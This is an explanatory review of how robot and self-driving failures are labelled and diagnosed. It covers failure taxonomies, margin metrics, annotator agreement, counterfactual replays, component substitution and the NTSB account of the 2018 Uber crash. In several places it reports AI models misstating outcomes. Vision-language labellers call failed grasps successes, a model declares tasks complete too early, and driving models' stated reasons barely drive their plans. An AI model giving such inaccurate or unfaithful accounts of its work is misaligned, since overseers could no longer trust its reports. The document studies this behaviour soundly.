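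Neither formula counts wrong exits, which were a common failure of the final agent in the paper. The infraction rates therefore need to appear alongside the success rate, which counts routes with a wrong exit as failures.

### Runs with more than one error

Suppose a robot misses a cup, grasps it on the second attempt and then puts it down in the wrong place. Labelling the run by its first error would record a missed grasp, although the robot recovered from that. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to placement. *WorldFailBench* (2026) uses two labels, one for the earliest clearly supported cause and one for the stage at which the task could no longer be completed.

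Other rules are simple enough for software to apply. *SC3-Eval* (2026) checks whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it, and names the failure after the first criterion violated. *RoboEval* (2025) records the farthest stage the run reached. If a robot picks up the wrong cup and drops it on the way to the shelf, the *SC3-Eval* rule gives a language failure, while the *RoboEval* rule could give a failure during carrying. Failure counts from papers with different rules are therefore not comparable.

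The clearest set of rules comes from Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*. They had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, control a simulated robot arm through 800 episodes of memory tasks. It succeeded in 737. They sorted the 63 failures by rules applied in a fixed order, and published a script that reproduces the counts:

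| Failure mode | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Declared the task complete too early | 25 |
| Touched a button by accident | 12 |
| Pressed a button too late | 11 |
| The software found no path for the commanded movement | 5 |
| Commanded a position out of the arm's reach | 4 |
| Gave an answer that the software could not read | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

Of the 25 early declarations, 23 came from a single task, in which the robot had to move a cube the way a video demonstrated. In all 23, the robot had pushed the cube but left its gripper closed, and the benchmark requires an open gripper at the end. A reminder in the prompt might therefore fix more than a third of all failures.

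The accidental and late presses also came from one task, in which pressing a button stops a moving cube. A developer would keep the gripper higher to prevent the accidental presses and start the movement earlier to prevent the late ones. The rule that separates the two relies partly on the model's description of each action, so a wrong description could cause a press to be misclassified.

### Measuring how far a run missed each requirement

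A failure mode puts a run in a category but doesn't record how close the run came to succeeding. Mensah and Kress-Gazit built SPECOLA, the tool behind their mug and stove tests, to measure this in simulators. The evaluator writes the task as a set of measurable requirements, and SPECOLA computes a signed margin for each. The margin is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. For an upper limit, it is

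margin = limit − measured value

Suppose a robot must stack two bowls with their centres at most 4 cm apart horizontally, and its arm must finish within 15 cm of where it started. If the centres are 3 cm apart, the margin for the bowls is +1 cm. If the arm finishes 21 cm from where it started, its margin is −6 cm. A run has to meet every requirement, so the margin for the whole task is the smallest of these margins, −6 cm.

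Requirements can also cover a period of time. If the limit on a wrist motor's torque is 12 newton-metres and three successive readings are 9, 13.5 and 10, the margins are +3, −1.5 and +2. The overall margin is the lowest of the three, −1.5, if the torque must stay within the limit throughout, and the highest, +3, if it must be within the limit at least once.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit applied six requirements to the bowl-stacking task, where π0.5's six failures in 25 runs had all received the same partial credit of 15 points. The margins show that one run failed only because the arms hadn't returned, another only because the bowls had tipped over, and the other four for both reasons. A scripted return movement might fix the first run, while the second would require work on how the robot places and releases the bowls.

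Margins also separate narrow failures from large ones. When the task was to put a box of chocolate pudding in a basket, the policy OpenVLA failed in 24 of 50 runs. One of these missed by 14.9 mm and looked much like a run by another policy that passed by 0.056 mm. Another missed by 448.5 mm because the robot had put a juice carton in the basket instead. The large negative margin shows that the run is worth watching, but not that the robot chose the wrong object.

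Combining margins into one number is less informative when the units differ. An arm that finishes 6 cm too far away has a margin of −0.06 in metres, while a bowl tilted 1 degree too far has a margin of −1. If the combined number is the smallest margin, it comes from the bowl even if the arm's error matters more, so reading the margins separately is better.

SPECOLA also requires exact positions and forces, so it currently works only in simulation, and it can't detect a fault that nobody wrote a requirement for. Within those limits, it partly answers the objection about effort, because an evaluator can write the requirements once and apply them to thousands of runs. Monitoring lengthened the control loop by about 18 percent on average. SPECOLA connects to CARLA, so evaluators could use the same method for driving.

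### How well people agree on the labels

People seem to agree less about how a run failed than about whether it failed. In *RoboLineage* (2026), two experts independently labelled 500 runs. They agreed on the outcome of 97 percent, but on the failure phase for only 91 percent. If the 91 percent includes successful runs, which usually have no failure phase to disagree about, agreement on the failures alone was lower. In *PROVE* (2026), where annotators judged only success or failure, a second annotator agreed with 95.4 percent of the first's labels on 1,000 runs.

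More detailed labels are more useful to a developer but harder to agree on. Three reviewers in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* labelled 30 failed runs without knowing which version of the system produced each one. They agreed unanimously on 26 runs when choosing between planning, navigation and manipulation, and on 24 with finer categories. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for the broad categories and 0.79 for the finer ones. With only 30 runs, the 95 percent interval for unanimous agreement on the finer labels is 63 to 90 percent.

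Disagreement on this scale matters when the counts are small. If robot A drops the object in 8 of its 20 failures and robot B in 6 of 20, relabelling one run for each robot could remove the difference.

Some datasets don't estimate how often annotators agree. One annotator produced all 756 records in *FailPoint-X* (2026), so readers can't tell how often another person would have chosen a different label. The written definitions help, such as the rule that a robot is "stuck" after at least two seconds without progress. A second person could also label a random sample of runs as a check, which would take fairly little work.

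### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models can label far more runs than people can, but their accuracy varies widely. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), labels from Google's Gemini agreed with the final human labels 82.2 percent on average, while agreement between people was 92.5 percent. Each run's Gemini score is the number of labels found in both Gemini's list and the human reference, divided by the number found in either. If the human reference lists a missed grasp and a collision and Gemini lists only the missed grasp, the run scores 50 percent. A run with no labels in either scores 100 percent, so including many successful runs would raise the average.

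Guru and colleagues found much lower accuracy when they asked models to classify each of their 611 runs as a success or one of the four failure modes. The best model chose the correct outcome 51.6 percent of the time and the worst 28.2 percent. A model that always answered that the robot had touched nothing graspable would have been right 29 percent of the time.

The two best models had almost the same accuracy but made very different errors:

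| Outcome | Human labels | Gemini 3.1 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched no graspable object | 177 | 114 | 161 |
| Wrong object | 157 | 257 | 191 |
| Success | 92 | 193 | 21 |
| Hit clutter | 26 | 10 | 12 |
| Failed to grasp the right object | 159 | 37 | 226 |

The human labels give a success rate of 15 percent and three failure modes that are about equally common. A developer who relied on Gemini 3.1 instead would put the success rate at 32 percent and think grasping was a minor problem, while one who relied on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 would put the rate at 3 percent and think grasping was the main problem.

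Gemini 3.1 labelled 74 of the 159 failed grasps as successes. This fits a bias that Navasardyan and colleagues found in the models they tested, which tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 made the opposite error, labelling 62 of the 92 successes as failed grasps.

The test may have made the task harder than necessary. The models received only eight frames from runs of up to 20 seconds, so a brief contact could fall between two frames. The simulator also stopped each run as soon as the robot succeeded, so the last frame of a success may look much like an unfinished grasp. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, a developer should compare a model's count for each failure mode with the count from a hand-labelled sample, because errors like these may not show up in overall accuracy.

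*Guardian* (2025) avoids uncertain labels by creating the failures itself. For example, it deletes a step from a correct plan or swaps two steps, so the right label is known in advance. These failures are useful for training and testing failure-detection models, although they may not resemble the errors that real policies make.

### One failure mode with several possible causes

A correct failure label doesn't necessarily identify the cause. A robot may drop a cup because its grip is too weak, because it underestimated the cup's weight, or because a camera error made it grasp the cup off-centre. All three failures would get the label "dropped object", but fixing the first requires a stronger grip, the second a better estimate of weight, and the third recalibrating the camera.

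Jedlicki and colleagues say their categories describe observable behaviour, not internal causes. In the button task, the model always named the pass on which it meant to stop the cube, but they didn't check whether it had counted the earlier passes correctly. Some of the late presses could therefore be counting errors.

A failure label can be useful even if it doesn't identify the cause. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a working robot for two kinds of failure, erratic movement and lack of progress. The distinction matters because someone may need to stop an erratic robot immediately, while a stalled one can usually wait. The monitor detected more than 97 percent of failures in tests on simulated and real robots, but Agia notes that monitoring does not explain why a policy behaves as it does.

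A method called "failure attribution" may not identify why a run failed. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) automatically labels failures to decide whether to improve a robot's grasping or its later movements. The paper cautions that these labels are not the true causes. It also scores its attribution model against the same labels, so a high score shows only that the model reproduces them. To find out why a robot dropped a cup, a developer would have to change one condition at a time, for example by repeating the run with a lighter cup.

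## Finding out why a run failed

A condition is a cause of a failure if changing it would have prevented the failure. If a robot with a wet gripper drops a cup that it would have held with a dry one, the wet gripper is a cause. A stronger grip might also have prevented the drop, so one failure can have several causes. To establish any of them, an investigator needs evidence of what would have happened if that condition had been different.

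Sometimes changing one condition isn't enough. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated a robot that turns a key with one hand and pushes a door with the other. In 119 failed attempts, the hands acted at different times and the push was also too weak for the lock. In replays of these attempts, correcting only the timing opened the door in 3, lowering only the force the lock required opened it in none, and doing both opened it in all 119.

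### Reading the logs and video

Recordings show the order of events, which often suggests a cause. Zimmerlin and colleagues examined failures of TransFuser++, the agent whose driving score they had raised by having it stop early. In one common failure, roadworks block the car's lane, so the car waits for a gap in oncoming traffic and moves into the opposite lane. While the traffic cones are in the camera image, the car's planned path leads back to its own lane. Once the cones leave the image, the path stays in the oncoming lane, and the car often hits another vehicle.

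The cones were still visible to the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, so Zimmerlin and colleagues suggest that the agent relies too much on its camera. That explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it. The recordings are also consistent with the agent having seen too few examples of the end of this manoeuvre. Restoring the cones in the camera image and rerunning the network would at least show whether their disappearance changes the path.

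Their other explanations have varying support:

| Failure | Proposed cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the oncoming lane | Relies too much on the camera | Conjecture |
| Hits a pedestrian at night | Never learned to brake as late as the headlights required | Conjecture |
| Doesn't yield to an emergency vehicle behind it | Has no rear camera, and lidar can't tell an ambulance from other vehicles | Follows from the sensors, but not tested |
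| Hits pedestrians in general | Copied a driver that braked before the pedestrian was clearly visible | Tested by retraining |
| Ignores short braking phases | Training gave braking too little weight | Partly tested by retraining |

TransFuser++ learned from recordings of a program that knows the exact position of every pedestrian, including those hidden behind parked cars. Zimmerlin and colleagues made the program brake later and more sharply, so that it stopped about 4 metres from a clearly visible pedestrian. Agents trained on the new recordings had about a quarter as many pedestrian collisions, although the program's own collision rate didn't change. The program's original braking style was therefore a cause of many of the agents' collisions. Zimmerlin and colleagues think the visible pedestrian gave the agents a clearer signal to learn from, but the sharper braking may also have helped.

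The last row of the table is for a model trained without the weights that made some speeds count more than others. Its driving score on short routes was 85, compared with 82 when the weights were used. But removing them affected all eight speed classes, whose weights had ranged from 0.29 for stopping to 4.76 for 16 metres per second, so the gain doesn't show that the low weight on braking was responsible for the lower score.

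Logs from many runs can also rule out a simple explanation. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) checks whether the driving agent DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user before hitting it. It had done so in 95.9 percent of collisions, and the paper concludes that the problem is planning. However, the paper counts a road user as detected if the agent detected it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so the detections could still have been intermittent or wrong about speed. Rerunning the collisions with perfect detections would show how many still happen.

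### Explanations written by a model

Vision-language models can also explain failures as well as label them. Two early systems for robots were REFLECT (2023), which used images and other sensor data, and AHA (2024), which writes an explanation from a sequence of images. According to Bonin and colleagues, researchers usually score such systems by whether they choose the right category or by how closely their explanation resembles a reference text. Resemblance is a weak test of whether an explanation gives the right cause, because "the cup slipped because the grip was weak" and "the cup slipped because the gripper was wet" share most of their words but describe problems that need different repairs.

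A fixed list of possible causes can also leave out the real one. *CorrectAD* (2025) shows a model the planned path and six camera views of a collision, then has it choose whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the collision. None of these options covers a car that detected everything correctly but made a poor decision.

The wording of a question can change the diagnosis. Bonin and colleagues showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL two images from each attempt to open the door and asked whether a particular hand had been late. They measured how often the model's answer ranked an attempt with that delay above one in which the push was too weak. Guessing would give 50 percent. Across three phrasings, the result ranged from 47 to 98 percent for the hand with the key and from 37 to 97 percent for the hand pushing the door. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal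 values reached 98 to 99 percent, so the model had the information even when the phrasing failed to bring it out.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-generated explanations on 12 past incidents involving Volvo's driverless haul trucks. For each incident, AI agents used the ticket, the truck's recording and the software as it was before engineers fixed the fault. In 10 cases, one of the three top-ranked explanations named a file that the engineers had changed in the fix.

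The AI agents were better at finding the right file than at explaining the failure. Two engineers who knew the fixes judged whether any of the three explanations identified the defect. One accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in four. In three cases, the agents found the right file or module, but both engineers rejected all their explanations.

In one incident, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that it should have treated as a drop-off. The person who reported it had noticed the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. But the defect was in the software's search for undrivable ground, which ran only below a certain speed and so switched off when the truck went over the limit. A single AI agent that read the reporter's theory followed it in all three of its explanations. When several AI agents worked separately, one that hadn't seen the theory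 found the defect, although the system ranked its explanation third.

### Reasons that driving models give for themselves

Some driving models write a reason, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, before they plan. The plan may not depend on this text, so the text may not explain a crash even if it seems to. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) calls reasoning "mechanistically faithful" if it is part of what produces the action. In a model with faithful reasoning, changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the text should also change the planned movement.

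Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, made this kind of edit in four driving models. Any change of wording can shift a plan slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of meaning = change in path after altering the meaning − change in path after a paraphrase

The effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result. It inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene, and the planned paths were nearly identical as long as the models had either camera images or the car's recent motion. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a small sideways error in the text describing the car's past positions sent the plan far off course, although the stated reasoning remained correct.

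A stated reason that doesn't influence the plan could still be true, because a pedestrian in the camera image might affect both the reason and the plan. Manalu and colleagues also erased the object named in the reason from the images and ran the models again. If the plan stays the same without the pedestrian, the pedestrian wasn't a cause of it. They conclude from both kinds of test that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving. An investigator should treat a model's stated reason as a hypothesis to check, even when it sounds convincing.

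### Attention and saliency maps

Attention maps show how much weight a network gives to each part of its input, and saliency maps estimate how much each part influenced the output. Both can point an investigator to something worth changing. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) uses such maps from three driving planners to predict planning errors. Prediction requires only that certain patterns in the maps tend to occur alongside errors.

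Saliency maps have well-known weaknesses as explanations. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some methods produce almost the same map when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. A map also shows which parts of the input influenced the output, but not how the network used them. If traffic cones appear bright on a map, the network may be treating them as obstacles, or it may have learned to change lanes whenever cones appear.

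### Changing one thing and running again

A controlled change to a scene can distinguish between such explanations. PlanT 2.0 works from exact object positions, so moving a cone only requires changing its coordinates. Gerstenecker and colleagues altered scenes in CARLA this way to see how the planned movement changed.

| Change | Planned movement |
|---|---|
| Move roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite lane or the side of the road | Swerves as if they still blocked the lane |
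| Remove the cones but leave the warning sign | Doesn't go around the sign |
| Turn the waiting car 10 to 15 degrees while traffic is oncoming | Jumps to normal driving speed |
| Move the car to within 6 metres of a parked car that is about to pull out | Drives at 36 km/h |
| Raise the speed limit from 50 to 120 km/h | Stops closer to a crossing pedestrian |

The first two changes show that the planner reacts to the cones largely regardless of whether they are in its way. Gerstenecker and colleagues found the effect of turning the car in all four scenes where they measured it. They attribute it to the program that PlanT 2.0 learned to copy, which starts to turn out only when the road is clear. In the training data, a turned car therefore almost always meant that it was safe to go.

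This explanation fits the results, but testing it would require retraining the planner on more varied recordings, which Gerstenecker and colleagues leave to future work. Their tests also compare plans at single moments, so they show that turning the car can make it drive into oncoming traffic, but not that this caused any particular crash. To show that, an investigator would have to rerun the crash with the car's angle corrected.

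### Separating a mirror's reflection from its surface

Changing only one condition is harder when the change is physical. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added mirrors to eight simulated robot tasks without changing the instructions or starting positions. They ran four policies 120 times in each condition and GPT-6 Astra 40 times.

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
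|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |

It would be easy to conclude that reflections confuse robots. But an upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests for two policies with matte panels of the same size in the same places. They report how often a run failed only with the mirror or only with the panel, which is enough to work out the success rates with panels:

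| Policy and setting | Nothing added | Matte panel | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

A panel that reflected nothing produced most of the drop seen with one mirror, about 91 percent of it for WALL-OSS and 83 percent for Awomo-0.5. With two mirrors, reflections accounted for much more of the drop, about 37 percent for WALL-OSS and 60 percent for Awomo-0.5.

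Liu and colleagues emphasise that 50 to 88 percent of mirror-specific failures happened without the robot touching the mirror or panel. This range covers only runs that failed with the mirror but succeeded both with the panel and with nothing added. WALL-OSS had only eight such failures with one mirror. The panels didn't completely isolate the effect of obstruction, because a granite-textured panel also changes what the cameras see. Oddly, two panels did less harm than one.

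In another experiment, the policy VPP2 had to push a T-shaped block away from a mirror. It failed all five attempts for each of two starting arrangements out of three. When Liu and colleagues let the simulated robot pass through the mirror but left the reflection visible, the policy succeeded in all five attempts for both arrangements. Covering the place where the block met its reflection didn't help. The mirror's solid surface was therefore a cause of these failures, although the experiment tested only one starting position for each arrangement.

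The mirrored tabletop gives better evidence that reflections matter, because it adds no obstacle. On three tasks, VPP2's success rate fell from 97.8 to 4.4 percent. The share of runs in which the robot closed its gripper on empty space and raised it rose from 0 to 95.6 percent. Liu and colleagues didn't test an unfamiliar matte tabletop, which would have helped separate the effect of reflections from that of a new surface.

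The problem occurs on a real robot as well as in simulation. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 77.5 percent of 40 runs without a mirror, 52.5 percent with an upright mirror and 27.5 percent with a mirrored tabletop. However, these runs had no matte panels for comparison.

### Replacing one component with the truth

Many driving systems divide their work among components. Perception detects other road users, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. In a simulator, an investigator can find out which component's error mattered:

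1. Replay the failed run unchanged and check that it fails again.
2. Replace the output of one component with the correct values from the simulator.
3. Run the scenario again, leaving the other components as they were.
4. If the failure disappears, that component's error was a cause.

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) did this for crashes and other dangerous situations in which, by its measures, only one component had made an error. The counts are averages over three repetitions.

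| Component | Failures | Prevented by the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 89.2% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 89.3% |
| Planning | 71.7 | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | 100% |

The results for perception and prediction are good evidence. Where the failure remained, the later components probably made a bad decision despite having correct information.

The 100 percent figures mean much less. Many paths may be safe, which makes a correct plan hard to define, so Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of planning and control with immediate braking. Braking prevents most collisions, whatever their cause. If a car hits a pedestrian because its camera missed them, braking would have prevented the crash even though the planner was not at fault.

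Many failures can't be traced to a single component. When Wang and colleagues ran two existing testing tools, this was true of 47 of the 98 failures from one and 190 of the 265 from the other. For these failures, an investigator may have to correct two components together.

The same approach works for software settings. *ROCAS* (2024) reruns simulated accidents while changing the scene and the driving software's settings to find which setting was responsible.

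Replays are informative only if the original failure is repeatable. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) identified the faulty component in every case with a real software bug, but sometimes missed the exact faulty message when the researchers had inserted the fault. Random differences between runs may have been the reason, since some vehicle states in the original run didn't occur in the replay. If a crash happens in only 60 percent of unchanged replays, one clean run after a correction proves little, because there was a 40 percent chance of a clean run even if the correction did nothing. The chance of five clean runs in a row would be only about 1 percent (0.4⁵).

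### Why this is harder for an end-to-end network

An end-to-end driving network turns camera images into a plan without separate components. Some of these networks also output a list of detected vehicles, but they may compute the plan from other internal values, so correcting the list might not change the plan. These values are just numbers, and an investigator doesn't know what the correct ones would be.

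Probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal values, can help researchers find out why a run failed. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) used probes to find wrong predictions about surrounding vehicles, then changed the network's internal values to match the correct predictions. The driving plan often improved, which suggests that the wrong predictions had contributed to the failures. In other cases, the plan was already reasonable despite imperfect predictions.

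Changing a network's internal values gives weaker evidence than replacing a component, because the change may also alter other information. A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. For example, Bonin and colleagues' classifier identified almost perfectly which hand was late, but the values it relied on were almost unrelated to those that determined the model's answer.

Another option is to change the camera images, but the edits must look realistic in every view and frame. Gerstenecker and colleagues avoided this by giving PlanT 2.0 exact object positions. They think their findings probably apply to camera-based agents in CARLA trained on the same kind of data, but they haven't tested this.

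### Explanations checked by a repair

A system that explains a failure can also propose a correction, and a robot can try it. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), which generates tests for driving software, treats a language model's explanation only as a candidate and leaves validation to running the scenario. Several robot systems go further and act on the diagnosis:

- *FailSafe* (2025) checks a robot arm every 10 steps and, if it finds a failure, outputs movements that the arm can execute directly.
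- *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) gives π0.5 corrective text and drawn symbols while it controls a real two-armed robot.
- *Recova* (2026) diagnoses a failure, tries a correction, verifies that it worked and keeps successful solutions. If nothing works, it asks a person for help.

A successful repair is better evidence for a diagnosis than a plausible explanation is, but it doesn't prove the diagnosis was right. A robot that missed a cup might succeed on the second attempt because it started from a slightly different position. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the repair with a plain retry and with a repair based on a deliberately wrong diagnosis. If all three work equally well, the diagnosis didn't help.

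Sometimes a recording doesn't contain enough information to diagnose a failure reliably. Bonin and colleagues showed that in the door task, when the hand with the key was late, the robot's sensor data didn't reveal whether the push had also been too weak. The force the lock required was hidden and varied between attempts. Confidently naming one cause would therefore be a guess, and the better answer is that the cause is unknown and the robot should correct both the timing and the force.

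### The 2018 Uber crash

On public roads, investigators can't rerun the crash itself, so they have to combine records from many sources. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
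|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | Recognised the danger, but began a one-second delay before acting |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car and sounded an alert |
| 0 | Hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

A crash count would record one pedestrian death, and a time-to-collision measure might show that the gap was closing. Neither would explain why the car didn't stop after detecting the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash.

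To explain that, the investigators had to know how the software worked. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

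Other evidence came from outside the software. Video from inside the car showed the safety operator looking down until about a second before the impact, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme. The investigators also examined how Uber supervised its operators and found that managers rarely checked the in-car recordings.

The report also describes how Volvo, which built the car, simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking in 20 variations of the crash. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. This is the same kind of evidence as a controlled rerun, though it depends on the simulation's accuracy and comes from the company that made the braking system.

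Several conditions therefore meet the definition of a cause, including the disabled braking and probably the operator's distraction. The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Choosing one main cause requires judging what people should have done, which a simulation can't do. The full list of causes is more useful for preventing the next crash.

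### When an investigation is worth its cost

The Uber investigation took 20 months. Most failures don't justify an investigation nearly that long, and some methods take far less time or money. In *MoDitector*, simulating one scenario took about three minutes. The AI agents that investigated Volvo's trucks cost a median of $8.69 per incident, and a single agent cost $0.94. These figures exclude the time engineers spend checking the explanations, which is probably the larger cost, since the two experts in the study by Seegers and colleagues often disagreed even though they knew the fixes.

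A precise diagnosis is more valuable when another failure would be more serious. Bonin and colleagues compared repair strategies on 386 failed attempts to open the door. A robot told the true cause repaired 289 on the first try, while a robot that checked only whether its hands had acted at the same time repaired 200. But if its first correction failed, the second robot corrected both timing and force, and after two tries each robot had repaired 297. When a failed attempt wastes only a few seconds, a rough diagnosis and another try may be enough. A car that has hit someone can't try again, so a detailed investigation is much easier to justify.

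A team that can investigate only some of its failures should include every severe one and a random sample of the rest. Choosing only failures with clear video or an obvious explanation would make easily identified causes look more common than they are. Replaying each chosen run several times unchanged is often the easiest useful step, because a failure that doesn't recur will be hard to explain by any of these methods.
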